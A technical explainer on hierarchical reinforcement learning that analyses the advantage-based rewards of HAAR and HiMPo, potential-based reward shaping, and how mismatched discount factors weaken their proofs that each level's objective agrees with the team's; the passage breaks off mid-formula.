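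One reviewer of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, found the submitted definition of the advantage ambiguous and proposed the conventional one, which takes an expectation for a given state and goal. The published paper uses that definition. The advantage is now precise, but the symbol in the proof now stands for the quantity that cannot change with the worker's actions.

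### The residual as a shaped reward

The residual has two parts:

R + [γ_m·V(s′) − V(s)]

The first is the environment's reward for the block. The second has the form that Ng, Harada and Russell called potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). To guide a learner, a designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. The learner receives an extra reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) for each move. This extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

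Other bonuses can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm on an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on one side of each circle and losing nothing on the other. With a potential, the agent would lose the bonus for riding closer when it rode away again, apart from a small effect of discounting.

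In HAAR, the manager's value function serves as the potential. The worker trains on the environment's own reward, spread evenly over each block, plus a shaping term that gives it early feedback on its progress. Li and colleagues mention only "some similarities" to potential-based shaping and stress that their method needs no prior knowledge to design the potential. With matched discounting, however, the worker's reward is exactly the global reward with potential-based shaping, even though it looks like a separate reward.

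Alignment therefore does not depend on an accurate value function. V cancels in the telescoping sum except for its value at the start, which the worker's policy cannot change. A fixed but inaccurate V changes only the constant b. The ranking of all policies, not just the best ones, stays the same. This also holds for a worker that can use only some policies because it observes only its own joints.

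This partly answers another question from the same reviewer, who asked whether the proof requires Markov states, where the current observation contains everything needed to predict what comes next. HAAR's worker cannot see the walls, and Li and colleagues concede that its observations are incomplete in this sense. The cancellation still works, but the first of the three conditions is a problem because it is harder to guarantee that a learner with incomplete observations improves on its own objective. The reviewer still recommended rejection, partly because the claim of approximately monotonic improvement rested on a few experiments instead of a proof.

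A good V speeds up learning. Klassen points out that if the potential V equals the optimal value of each state, the best achievable shaped return is zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. The best choice then gives a shaped reward of 0 on average and every worse choice gives less, so the learner no longer has to look ahead. If V is instead the same tiny number everywhere, the shaping term is practically zero and the worker is left with the environment's rare rewards.

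### The end of an episode

The cancellation leaves one more term, the potential of the last state. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks this term to nothing as long as the potential is bounded. In a task that stops after N steps, it remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shaped return as

shaped return = original return + γᴺ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

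The learner can influence its last state, though not its first, so the last state's potential can change which action it prefers. Grześ gives an example in which one action ends the episode with a reward of 0 in a state with a potential of 1,000, while another ends it with a reward of 100 in a state with a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worse action yields 0.9·1,000 = 900 after shaping and the better one yields 100 + 0.9·10 = 109, so the learner chooses the worse one. If every state where an episode ends has a potential of 0, the actions yield their original rewards of 0 and 100, and the learner chooses the better one.

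For HAAR, this means that V(s′) has to be 0 in the last block of every episode. The simulated ant's episodes in the maze end when it reaches the target, falls over or runs out of time. Running out of time is the easiest case to get wrong, because the ant may be in the middle of a corridor, in a state to which the manager assigns a high value. According to Grześ, such a state also counts as terminal for that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a learned potential will not necessarily be zero at the end of an episode. HAAR's published formula has no special case for endings, so whoever implements it has to add one.

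### A potential that changes during training

The manager's value function improves during training, so HAAR's potential changes between updates. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) treats this as harmless, citing Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem, which extends the guarantee to changing potentials. Bahrpeyma is more cautious, noting that the theorem requires the shaping reward for each move to use the old state's potential when the agent left it and the new state's potential when the agent reached it. If the potential also depends on the learner's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner, which does not ensure that the original task's optimum is preserved.

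HAAR largely avoids the first problem because it computes all the worker's rewards for a batch before updating on them. If it uses one version of V throughout the batch, the theorem for fixed potentials applies to that update. The next batch has a new V, so the worker trains on a series of tasks with differently shaped rewards. As long as the manager's policy stays fixed, the worker's policies rank in the same order under all of these tasks. The theorem does not guarantee that the worker will learn well from them.

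A change that has no effect in theory can still affect learning. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding the same constant to every state's potential improved the results of shaping with neural networks.

### Mixing the advantage with other rewards

Later methods often combine HAAR's reward with another one. In *HAVEN* (2021), a method for teams of agents, the workers at each step receive 1/k of the manager's advantage plus the environment's reward. If the advantage is computed as a residual, this sum roughly counts the environment's reward twice, which doesn't change how policies rank, apart from differences in discounting.

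*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead weights the advantage by λ and the worker's own reward by 1−λ, so the proof covers only the advantage term. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a change in the worker's policy lowers the advantage term by 2 but raises the worker's own return by 3. The combined objective rises by 0.5·3 − 0.5·2 = 0.5, although the team does worse. The mixture is aligned only if the worker's own reward is also aligned, or has too little weight to outweigh the advantage.

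### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested HAAR on three tasks with simulated robots. In Ant Maze, a four-legged robot receives a reward of 1,000 for walking through a C-shaped maze to a target. Falling over reduces the reward by 10 and ends the episode. In Swimmer Maze, a swimming robot that cannot fall over must solve the same maze. In Ant Gather, the four-legged robot receives 1 for each item of food it collects and −1 for each bomb it fails to avoid. The manager observes the robot's surroundings through a range sensor with 20 rays, and neither level receives the robot's coordinates.

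The paper compares HAAR with SNN4HRL, which starts from the same pre-trained skills but freezes them and trains only the manager, and with non-hierarchical TRPO. Each learning curve is the average of five runs.

HAAR learned faster than SNN4HRL and reached higher scores in all three tasks. In Swimmer Maze, it succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training. TRPO alone had a success rate close to zero in both mazes. Its score in Ant Gather rose only because the robot learned to avoid the penalty for falling by standing still. SNN4HRL did better in Swimmer Maze than in Ant Maze, which Li and colleagues attribute to the swimmer being unable to trip, even with unrefined skills. After training with HAAR, the ant had one skill for turning right and one for walking forward, and it used both to get through the maze.

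The comparison with SNN4HRL shows that continuing to train the skills on the task helps. It does not show how much the advantage reward contributes, because no comparison included the same worker trained on the environment's reward alone. The NeurIPS reviewer also noticed that SNN4HRL needed about 600 rounds in this comparison to reach a success rate of 20 per cent, while its original paper reported about ten rounds. According to a footnote in the published version, the rounds differ in length, and the results agree when measured in time steps.

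Li and colleagues also tried two goal-based methods, HIRO and HAC, in Ant Maze but left them out of the reported results. Both methods reward the worker for getting close to a goal state, and they could not calculate meaningful distances without coordinates. They did no better than TRPO, even when the target was directly in front of the robot. This supports the claim that HAAR works without a hand-picked goal space, but it is little evidence about which method is better when coordinates are available, as they were in most earlier experiments of this kind.

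Li and colleagues also transferred trained policies to a mirrored maze and a spiral maze. When they transferred both levels, the robot succeeded often from the start, and in the spiral maze it very quickly reached the best performance. They report that learning was also significantly faster when they transferred only the worker. The reviewer thought this second benefit was small and suggested that it might come from observations that carry over between mazes instead of from HAAR's reward.

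HAAR's good start depends on its pre-trained skills. These come from SNN4HRL's pre-training procedure, which rewards the robot for moving fast and for making its skills distinguishable from one another. The skills matter because, in a maze that gives a reward only at the target, an untrained manager has no reason to value one place above another. Until the robot has found the target at least once, the residuals therefore carry almost no information about how to get there. The worker is aligned throughout, but at first it has almost nothing to learn from. A robot that can already walk in several directions will find the target much sooner. When Li and colleagues started from random skills in Ant Maze, HAAR still outperformed SNN4HRL, but it did better with pre-trained skills. They describe the influence of the starting skills on performance as "dramatic".

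## How is the proof extended to a manager, sub-managers and workers?

Li and colleagues proved their result for one manager and one worker. HiMPo (hierarchical message-passing policy), the method of Marzi and colleagues, allows many workers and adds sub-managers between them and the manager. The manager's advantage therefore has to reach the workers through the sub-managers.

Earlier methods had already applied advantage-based rewards to teams, but with only two levels. Xu, Bai and colleagues designed the rewards in one such method, HAVEN, to counter the instability that arises when several levels and several agents learn at once. Marzi and colleagues object that workers in these methods learn from the whole team's reward, which does not show each worker's contribution. HiMPo instead starts from each worker's own reward.

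### How the three levels make decisions

In HiMPo, information moves up the hierarchy before goals move down. Each worker turns its observation into a list of numbers and exchanges messages with nearby workers. Each sub-manager combines its workers' lists and exchanges messages with neighbouring sub-managers, and the manager combines the lists of all the sub-managers. The manager then sends each sub-manager a goal. The sub-manager uses that goal and what it has learned about each worker to produce that worker's goal. The worker chooses its action from its goal, its own observation and its neighbours' messages. In the experiments, a goal is a list of 64 numbers.

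All workers share one policy, and all sub-managers share another. Two robots in the warehouse still behave differently, because they observe different things and receive different goals. The messages affect how well a policy can choose, but the proof does not depend on them because it treats each policy as a rule that produces choices, regardless of how it works internally.

### The rewards at each level

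Each reward in HiMPo belongs to a single goal or action. A manager with two sub-managers sends two goals at a time and receives a separate reward for each, and a sub-manager with two workers does the same. The rewards are:

manager's reward for a goal = the mean, over the workers under that sub-manager, of the environment's reward to each worker during the next Kα steps

sub-manager's reward for a goal = (1/K) · (manager's advantage) + the environment's reward to that worker during the next α steps

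worker's reward per step = (1/α) · (sub-manager's advantage)

The fractions divide the higher level's advantage evenly among the decisions the lower level makes while a goal lasts. A sub-manager makes K decisions for each of the manager's goals, so each decision earns 1/K of the manager's advantage. A worker acts α times for each goal from its sub-manager, so each action earns 1/α of the sub-manager's advantage.

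The sub-manager's reward includes the worker's own reward because the manager's advantage is the same for every worker in an area. If one robot in the north area delivers three parcels and the other delivers one, the manager's advantage alone would give the sub-manager equal credit for the goals it sent to each.

None of these formulas measures whether a worker achieved its goal. A HiMPo worker that ignores its goal and delivers a parcel gets the same reward as if it had been told to deliver it. Under reward hiding, it would get nothing. The HiMPo worker will learn to respond to goals only if they help it get more reward, for instance because they contain information about parts of the warehouse that it cannot observe.

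As in HAAR, the advantage has to be the one-step residual, which uses the rewards and states that actually follow a goal. HiMPPO, the version of HiMPo trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates advantages with a standard formula that adds later residuals to the first, each weighted by a further factor of γλ. Marzi and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for the workers but to 0 for the manager and sub-managers, so their advantages include only the first residual, as required.

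The proof would fail with a larger λ at the upper levels. If the manager's λ were 0.95, the residual of its second decision would count towards the estimates for both its first and second goals, 1.95 times in all, while the residual of its first decision would count only once. Suppose a change in the workers' policy lowers the first residual by 1.5 and raises the second by 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return falls by 1.5 − 0.99 = 0.51, but the sum of the estimates rises by 0.99·1.95 − 1.5 = 0.43. The levels below would therefore be rewarded for a change that lowers the team's return.

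### One goal followed down the hierarchy

Suppose the warehouse manager sends the north sub-manager a goal at step 0. As in the earlier example, α is 5 and K is 2, so the goal lasts ten steps. All discount factors are 0.99, and the following figures are invented. During the ten steps, robot A delivers three parcels and robot B delivers one.

The manager's reward for the goal is the mean of 3 and 1, which is 2. If the manager's value for the north area is 20 at both step 0 and step 10, its advantage is 2 + 0.99·20 − 20 = 1.8. The sub-manager made two decisions for each robot in these ten steps, so the reward for each decision is half of the manager's advantage, or 0.9, plus the number of parcels the robot delivered during that decision's five steps.

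| Robot and steps | Parcels | Sub-manager's reward | Sub-manager's value, start → end | Sub-manager's advantage | Worker's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0–4 | 1 | 1.9 | 10 → 11 | 2.79 | 0.558 |
| A, 5–9 | 2 | 2.9 | 11 → 10 | 1.80 | 0.360 |
| B, 0–4 | 1 | 1.9 | 10 → 8 | −0.18 | −0.036 |
| B, 5–9 | 0 | 0.9 | 8 → 9 | 1.81 | 0.362 |

In the first row, for example, the sub-manager's advantage is 1.9 + 0.99·11 − 10 = 2.79, and robot A receives a fifth of that for each step.

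Robot B delivers a parcel in its first five steps but earns a slightly negative reward. This is because it ends up somewhere with poor prospects, perhaps in an aisle with nothing left to collect. In the next five steps it delivers nothing but returns to a better place, and it earns about as much per step as robot A does for delivering two parcels.

The learner can only calculate the rewards from the top down, and only after the ten steps have passed. At step 5 the manager's advantage is still unknown, because it depends on the state at step 10. The learner therefore records what happens during the ten steps and then computes the rewards for all levels.

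Although the workers do not receive the environment's reward directly, it is still part of what they earn. Substituting the upper levels' rewards into the worker's formula gives

worker's reward per step = (1/α) · [(1/K) · (mean reward in the area + change in the manager's value) + worker's own reward + change in the sub-manager's value],

where each change in value is the discounted value at the end minus the value at the start. Suppose robot B delivers one more parcel while all the values stay the same. The mean reward in the area rises by 0.5, so over the ten steps each robot earns 0.5 more. Robot B also earns 1 for its own parcel, which makes 1.5 in total. Both robots benefit from the parcel, but the one that delivered it benefits most.

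### The global objective

Marzi and colleagues define the global objective as the expected return of a single worker. Let R₀ be the sum of the environment's rewards to that worker during the manager's first interval of Kα steps, R₁ the sum during the next interval, and so on. Then

J_global = E[R₀ + γ_m·R₁ + γ_m²·R₂ + …],

where γ_m is the manager's discount factor. If all workers are alike, the team return is this amount multiplied by the number of workers, so anything that raises one also raises the other.

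This is not the usual return, which discounts at every time step. J_global discounts only once per manager decision, and all rewards within an interval have the same weight. With an interval of ten steps and γ set to 0.99, the weights are:

| Step at which a reward arrives | Weight in the usual return | Weight in J_global |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.914 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.818 |

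The two objectives can therefore rank policies differently. Suppose a robot can either deliver a parcel at step 0 with a probability of 0.95 or deliver it at step 9 with certainty. The certain delivery scores higher under J_global (1 against 0.95) but lower under the usual return (0.914 against 0.95). A policy that is optimal for J_global may be too slow for someone who wants to discount by 0.99 at every step, because J_global is closer to a usual return with a discount factor of 0.999 per step.

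The objective also depends on the length of the manager's interval. If the manager sent goals every 20 steps instead of every ten, a reward at step 200 would have a weight of 0.904 instead of 0.818. A designer who changes K or α without adjusting γ_m therefore changes what the hierarchy is trained to maximise, as well as how it does so.

HAAR's manager also sums the rewards within each interval before discounting, so the objective in the two-level proof has the same form. This choice keeps the theorem about the manager exact.

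### The premises and the manager's theorem

The proofs below assume the following:

- Only one level's policy changes, and the policies of the other levels stay as they were.
- All workers have the same kinds of observations and actions, the same reward function and the same expected return. The sub-managers are also alike.
- Each worker keeps the same sub-manager throughout, so the hierarchy is fixed.
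- For the sub-managers and workers, the discount factors are close to one, and K and α are not too large.

Theorem 3.1 concerns the manager. Its objective is the discounted sum of its rewards, and each reward is a mean over the workers in an area. The average of a mean is the mean of the averages, so the order of the two can be swapped:

J_manager = E[mean of R₀ + γ_m·(mean of R₁) + …] = mean over workers of E[R₀ + γ_m·R₁ + …]

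Because all workers have the same expected return, every term in the last expression's mean equals J_global, so the mean does too. Every step is an equality. The theorem requires identical workers, but it holds for any discount factor and goal length because J_global already uses the manager's own interval and discount factor.

If the workers differ, the equality has no clear meaning. Suppose robot A has an expected return of 24 and robot B has 16. The manager's objective for the north area is then the average, 20, which equals neither robot's return. The manager would still be maximising the average return in its area, but the proof as written no longer applies.

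### From the manager to the sub-managers

The sub-managers and workers need the telescoping sum again. Let A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on be the manager's residuals in successive intervals, calculated with the manager's value function under the old policies. If any one level changes its policy, the change in the global objective is

Δ = J_global(new) − J_global(old) = E_new[A₀ + γ_m·A₁ + γ_m²·A₂ + …].

This is the performance-difference lemma, with one term for each manager decision. The values cancel except for the one at the start, whose average is J_global(old) by Theorem 3.1. The equation is exact, and it holds whichever level changes because E_new averages over what happens under the new combination of policies.

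Theorem 3.2 connects the sub-manager's objective to Δ. In each interval, the sub-manager sends a given worker K goals. Write r₀₀ for the worker's environment reward after the first goal of the first interval, r₀₁ after the second goal, r₁₀ after the first goal of the second interval, and so on. If K is 2, the sub-manager's objective is

J_sub = E_new[(A₀/2 + r₀₀) + γ_s·(A₀/2 + r₀₁) + γ_s²·(A₁/2 + r₁₀) + γ_s³·(A₁/2 + r₁₁) + …],

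where γ_s is the sub-manager's discount factor. The terms with A and the terms with r can be added up separately.

For any K, each manager residual appears K times in a row, with weights that shrink by γ_s each time. Adding up each group gives

advantage part = c · E_new[A₀ + γ_sᴷ·A₁ + γ_s²ᴷ·A₂ + …],

with c = (1 + γ_s + … + γ_sᴷ⁻¹)/K = (1 − γ_sᴷ)/(K(1 − γ_s)).

So far everything is exact. The sum would be Δ if γ_sᴷ were equal to γ_m, and here the proof makes its first approximation. If both discount factors are close to one and K is not too large, then γ_sᴷ is also close to one, and Marzi and colleagues treat it as equal to γ_m. This gives

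advantage part ≈ c·Δ.

The worker's own rewards add up to

own-reward part = E_new[(r₀₀ + γ_s·r₀₁ + …) + γ_sᴷ·(r₁₀ + γ_s·r₁₁ + …) + …] ≈ E_new[R₀ + γ_m·R₁ + …] = J_global(new).

This line again replaces γ_sᴷ with γ_m, and it drops the discounting inside each interval because J_global has no such discounting. If K is 2 and every discount factor is 0.99, the first four weights in the sub-manager's sum are 1, 0.99, 0.980 and 0.970, and the proof replaces them with 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99. The last equality uses the premise that workers are alike, because it equates one worker's expected return with every worker's.

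Adding the two parts gives

J_sub ≈ c·Δ + J_global(new) = c·Δ + Δ + J_global(old) = k_σ·Δ + J_global(old),

with k_σ = 1 + (1 − γᴷ)/(K(1 − γ)).

This constant has a single γ because the paper treats the discount factors as interchangeable. For γ = 0.99 and K = 2, c is (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995, and k_σ is 1.995. The constant is close to 2 because the sub-manager benefits from better performance twice, once through the manager's advantage and once through the worker's own reward.

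J_global(old) does not depend on the sub-manager's new policy, so J_sub has the form a·J_global + b, with a = k_σ. For any discount factor between 0 and 1, c also lies between 0 and 1, so k_σ is positive. The sub-manager is therefore aligned to the extent that the two approximations hold, and the theorem can fail only where the proof replaces one set of weights with another.

In HAAR, the whole relation became exact when the worker's discount factor was set so that both levels discounted equally over a block. A designer could similarly choose γ_s here so that γ_sᴷ equals γ_m. This would make the advantage part exact but not the own-reward part, because the sub-manager would still discount rewards within an interval, which J_global does not.

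### From the sub-managers to the workers

Theorem 3.3 repeats the argument one level down. Let B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on be the sub-manager's residuals for successive goals to one worker, calculated with the sub-manager's value function under the old policies. Each residual is paid out over α steps, so the worker's objective is

J_worker = k_ω · E_new[B₀ + γ_wᵅ·B₁ + γ_w²ᵅ·B₂ + …],

with k_ω = (1 − γ_wᵅ)/(α(1 − γ_w)), where γ_w is the worker's discount factor. This is exact. For γ_w = 0.99 and α = 5, k_ω is about 0.980.

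The next step replaces γ_wᵅ with γ_s, which is an approximation. After that, the values inside the residuals cancel as before, except for the one at the start. Its average is J_sub(old), the sub-manager's return under the old policies. What remains is

J_worker ≈ k_ω · [(sub-manager's return with the new workers) − J_sub(old)].

To finish, the proof has to express the sub-manager's return with the new workers in terms of J_global. The algebra of Theorem 3.2 does this. That theorem was about a change in the sub-manager's policy, but its steps only add up the rewards that occur under a new combination of policies, and the new part can just as well be the workers. This brings in the approximations of Theorem 3.2 as well:

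J_worker ≈ k_ω · [k_σ·Δ + J_global(old) − J_sub(old)].

The last two terms do not depend on the workers' new policy, so the workers are aligned too, with a = k_ω·k_σ. For the settings above, a is 0.980·1.995, or about 1.96. The two terms also nearly cancel, because when no policy changes, Δ is 0 and Theorem 3.2 gives J_sub(old) ≈ J_global(old). The worker's objective is therefore close to zero before a change and close to 1.96·Δ after it.

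The example with robot B's extra parcel gives nearly the same factor without the algebra. The parcel raised the mean reward in the area by 0.5. It raised the two robots' rewards by 0.5 and 1.5, a mean of 1, or twice as much. Discounting within the intervals accounts for the difference between 2 and 1.96.

Marzi and colleagues state Theorem 3.3 for γ_w and γ_s close to one and α not too large. The proof relies on Theorem 3.2, so it also requires γ_m to be close to one and K not to be too large.

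As in HAAR, an error in a fixed value function changes only the constant b if the weights match. If they match only approximately, some of the error remains.

To compare the three results, suppose that J_global is 20 under the old policies and that one level changes its policy in a way that raises it to 21. If all the approximations held exactly, the level's own objective would change as follows:

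| Level that changes | Own objective before | Own objective after |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 20 | 21 |
| Sub-managers | 20 | about 22.0 |
| Workers | 0 | about 1.96 |

Marzi and colleagues write each theorem as an equation between the maximum of a level's own objective and the maximum of J_global. Taken literally, this is true only for the manager. If the maximum of J_global were 21 in each case, the maximum of the sub-managers' objective would be about 22 and that of the workers' about 1.96. The algebra instead supports the claim that the same policies maximize both a level's own objective and J_global.

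The argument also works without sub-managers. The worker then receives a share of the manager's advantage directly, the sub-manager's constant disappears, and the result is HAAR's theorem for a team of identical workers. Marzi and colleagues use this two-level version in some of their experiments.

### The missing error bound

The theorems for sub-managers and workers hold when the discount factors are "approximately one" and the intervals are "not too large", but the paper does not specify how close or how large. It also gives no bound on how far a level's objective can deviate from the straight line.

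The proof does show how such a bound would have to be built. Suppose the sub-manager's objective differs from k_σ·Δ + J_global(old) by at most ε_s, whichever of the lower levels changes. Suppose also that replacing γ_wᵅ with γ_s changes the worker's objective by at most ε_w. The worker's objective then differs from its straight line by at most

ε = ε_w + k_ω·ε_s,

because the proof multiplies the sub-manager's return by k_ω. If ε_s is 0.3 and ε_w is 0.2, ε is about 0.49. By the rule for approximate relations given earlier, only a rise of more than 2ε, about 0.99, in the worker's objective would guarantee a rise in J_global. With a slope of 1.96, that is what the workers would earn for raising J_global by about 0.5. They could earn smaller amounts while making the team slightly worse.

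A fourth level would add another error of the same kind. The workers at the bottom would inherit the errors of every level above them, each multiplied by the constants in between. For levels that receive only an advantage, those constants are at most 1, so no error grows as it passes down, but the errors still add up. A proof for three levels therefore does not show that a much deeper hierarchy would be equally well aligned.

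### Alignment without convergence

The theorems also do not show that training will reach any particular value of J_global. Suppose all the relations were exact, only one level changed at a time, and no update lowered that level's own objective. J_global could then never fall. If rewards are bounded, returns are too, so J_global would converge. But it could converge to 6, as in the earlier warehouse example, where 10 was possible.

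Actual training does not guarantee even that much. A PPO update relies on a limited sample of experience and can lower the objective it is meant to raise. Marzi and colleagues also train all levels at the same time to make better use of their data, which violates the assumption that the other levels stay fixed. They justify this with earlier experiments in which it did not harm performance.

Convergence needs a separate argument about how the updates at different levels affect one another. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this for a hierarchy with two levels, but it does not analyse HiMPo's rewards. In its experiments, the lower level received an intrinsic reward plus the environment's reward multiplied by a weight ζ, and training converged faster when ζ was above zero than when it was zero. HiMPo's workers do not correspond to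 the case where ζ is zero, because the environment's reward already reaches them through the sub-manager's advantage. The result therefore does not show that they would learn faster if they also received the environment's reward directly.

Nobody appears to have published an error bound or a convergence proof for HiMPo since Marzi and colleagues posted their paper in July 2025.

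## How near to one must the discount factors be, and how far apart may the time scales lie?

The proofs for HAAR and HiMPo both treat γ_wᵏ, the worker's discount over a block of k steps, as equal to γ_m, the manager's discount. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that in typical settings the discount factors are close to one and k is "not exceedingly large", but in their own experiments γ_wᵏ and γ_m are far apart.

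### The size of the mismatch

In Ant Maze, both discount factors were 0.99, and a block lasted ten steps by the end of training. The manager therefore discounts a block by 0.99 and the worker by 0.99¹⁰, which is 0.904. The difference compounds from block to block:

| Blocks ahead | Manager's weight | Worker's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.366 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.0066 |
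| Sum over all blocks | 100 | 10.5 |

The sums differ by 89.5, so if no residual exceeds D in absolute value, the worker's weighted sum of residuals can differ from the manager's by up to 89.5·D. Since the manager's sum cannot exceed 100·D, a guarantee with an error this large would be nearly useless.

The mismatch can also change whether a new policy counts as an improvement. Suppose a change in the worker's policy raises the residual of the first block by 1 and lowers the residual of the block twenty blocks later by 3. The global objective changes by 1 − 0.818·3 = −1.45 with the manager's weights, but by 1 − 0.134·3 = +0.60 with the worker's. The worker would therefore adopt a policy that lowers the global objective, so "same improvements" fails.

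Marzi and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.99 at every level. In their three-level experiment, with α = 5 and K = 2, the effective horizon is 100 time steps for a worker, 500 for a sub-manager and 1,000 for the manager.

Neither paper reports a comparison of discount factors. Li and colleagues did not search systematically for good settings, and Marzi and colleagues searched mainly over network sizes and learning rates. The choice of 0.99 at every level is therefore a convention, and the results do not show that it works better than the alternatives.

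### Matching the discount factors

The mismatch disappears if the designer sets

γ_w = γ_m^(1/k).

For γ_m = 0.99 and k = 10, this gives 0.998995. With this value, the two columns of the table are identical and, as shown earlier, the two-level proof is exact. Li and colleagues' proof contains this formula, but only as an approximation to the worker's actual discount factor.

With three levels, the designer can match each level's discount factor to that of the level above. If the manager's factor is 0.99, the sub-manager's is 0.99^(1/2) = 0.99499 and the worker's is again 0.998995. The only remaining error is the one noted earlier, which comes from the sub-manager's discounting within the manager's intervals. If a worker earns at most 1 per sub-manager goal, its rewards can add up to 200 in the global objective, and this error is at most 0.5. With a factor of 0.99 at every level, the corresponding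 error can reach 100.

The designer could instead keep the worker's factor at 0.99 and lower the manager's to 0.904. The proof would be just as exact, but the manager's horizon would shrink from about 1,000 time steps to about 100, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a manager.

Raising the worker's factor also lengthens its effective horizon from 100 steps to about 1,000, which can make a good policy harder to learn. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues note in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) that the effort of finding an optimal policy depends on 1/(1−γ). For some methods that learn without a model of the environment, the worst-case bound on the experience needed grows with the cube of this number, so a horizon ten times as long could require a thousand times as much experience. A worker with a good value function to guide it should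 need far less, but the bound is still a reason a designer might prefer a short-sighted worker.

### What a mismatched worker maximises

Write β for γ_wᵏ, the worker's discount per block. Apart from a positive constant, the worker maximises the expected value of

δ₀ + β·δ₁ + β²·δ₂ + …, where δₙ = Rₙ + γ_m·V(sₙ₊₁) − V(sₙ).

Rₙ is the environment's total reward in block n, and V is the manager's value function. The state s₁ appears twice in this sum. The first block contributes γ_m·V(s₁) and the second contributes −β·V(s₁). With matched factors they cancel, and otherwise (γ_m − β)·V(s₁) is left over. The same happens at the end of every block, so the worker's objective is

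J_worker = c · E_new[−V(s₀) + Σ βⁿ·(Rₙ + (γ_m − β)·V(sₙ₊₁))], summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

where c is the positive constant from the two-level proof.

A mismatched worker thus discounts the environment's rewards more steeply than the manager does, but it receives an extra reward at the end of each block for reaching a state that the manager values. For β = 0.904, this extra reward is 0.086 times the manager's estimate of that state's value.

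Suppose the team earns 1 in every block forever, so that the manager's value is 100 everywhere. In the worker's sum, the environment's rewards now add up to only 10.5, and the payments add up to 89.5. The total is 100 again. The manager's estimates fill in exactly the weight that the steeper discounting removed. In general, the share that comes from estimates is

1 − (worker's effective horizon)/(manager's effective horizon),

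with both horizons counted in blocks. This ratio is a better guide than the closeness of either factor to one. With a manager's horizon of 100 blocks, a designer who wants the share to stay below a tenth needs a worker that looks at least 90 blocks ahead. If blocks last ten steps, γ_w has to be about 0.9989.

The worker's discount factor can also be too high. If γ_w is 0.9995, then β is 0.995, and the worker's end-of-block reward becomes −0.005 times the manager's estimate. The worker then gives late rewards more weight than the manager does, and is penalized slightly for each block that ends in a state the manager values highly.

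The estimates substitute well for some later rewards and poorly for others. If a robot drives into an aisle with nothing left to collect, V falls at once. This lowers the worker's reward in the same block, even if the missing parcels would only have arrived hundreds of steps later. But V estimates what happens if behavior stays the same, so it does not reflect how the new worker will act in later blocks.

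That is what went wrong in the example with the loss of 3. Suppose the robot learns to drive faster, which saves time in the wide aisle where it starts but makes it drop parcels in a narrow aisle twenty blocks later. A robot that could tell the aisles apart would learn to drive fast only in the wide one, but HAAR's worker observes only its own joints, so it might have to drive fast in both or in neither. With β = 0.904, it would choose to drive fast in both.

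The worker's sum has the same form as HiMPPO's formula for advantages, which Schulman and colleagues proposed in 2015 under the name generalised advantage estimation. Setting that formula's weight per residual, γ_m·λ, equal to β gives

λ = β/γ_m,

which is 0.914 for k = 10. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and only actual rewards count. At λ = 0, the value of the next state stands for everything that comes after it. A lower λ makes the estimate less noisy, because it depends less on chance events far ahead, but more sensitive to errors in V. This λ follows from the discount factors and the length of a block. It is separate from the λ that a designer sets when computing the manager's advantage.

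### Errors in the manager's values

When the discount factors are matched, an error in a fixed V changes only the constant in the worker's objective, but when they differ, it can change which policy maximizes that objective.

A robot delivers a parcel in one block out of ten, so it earns 0.1 per block on average. The manager correctly values the robot's present place at 0.1·100 = 10, but wrongly gives a value of 12 to a nearby dead end where a robot earns nothing. If the robot goes there, which takes one block, and then waits forever, the true loss is 10.

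The first block ends in the overrated dead end, so its residual is 0.99·12 − 10 = +1.88. Every block of waiting afterwards has a residual of 0.99·12 − 12 = −0.12. If the robot carries on working instead, every residual is 0.1 + 0.99·10 − 10 = 0. The sums are:

| Worker's discounting | First block | All later blocks | Total for waiting | Total for working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (β = 0.99) | +1.88 | −0.12·99 = −11.88 | −10.00 | 0 |
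| Mismatched (β = 0.904) | +1.88 | −0.12·9.46 = −1.135 | +0.745 | 0 |

With matched factors, the many small losses cancel the undeserved bonus, and the total equals the true loss. The mismatched worker discounts most of those small losses away, so waiting gives it a higher return. The same would happen with any estimate above about 11.2 for the dead end.

If every value is wrong by at most E, the errors can shift the comparison between two policies by up to 1.79·E for k = 10, ignoring the constant c. In later updates, the manager would see robots earn nothing in the dead end and lower its estimate, which should correct the mistake after some wasted training. The harm is greatest early, when the manager has seen little and its values are least reliable.

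### Improvement over repeated updates

The mismatched objective has a literature of its own. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, studied it for learners without levels. Their agent has a discount factor γ and a value function V for its present policy. It looks for a new policy that maximises the expected value of

Σ (κγ)ᵗ · [rₜ + γ(1−κ)·V(sₜ₊₁)],

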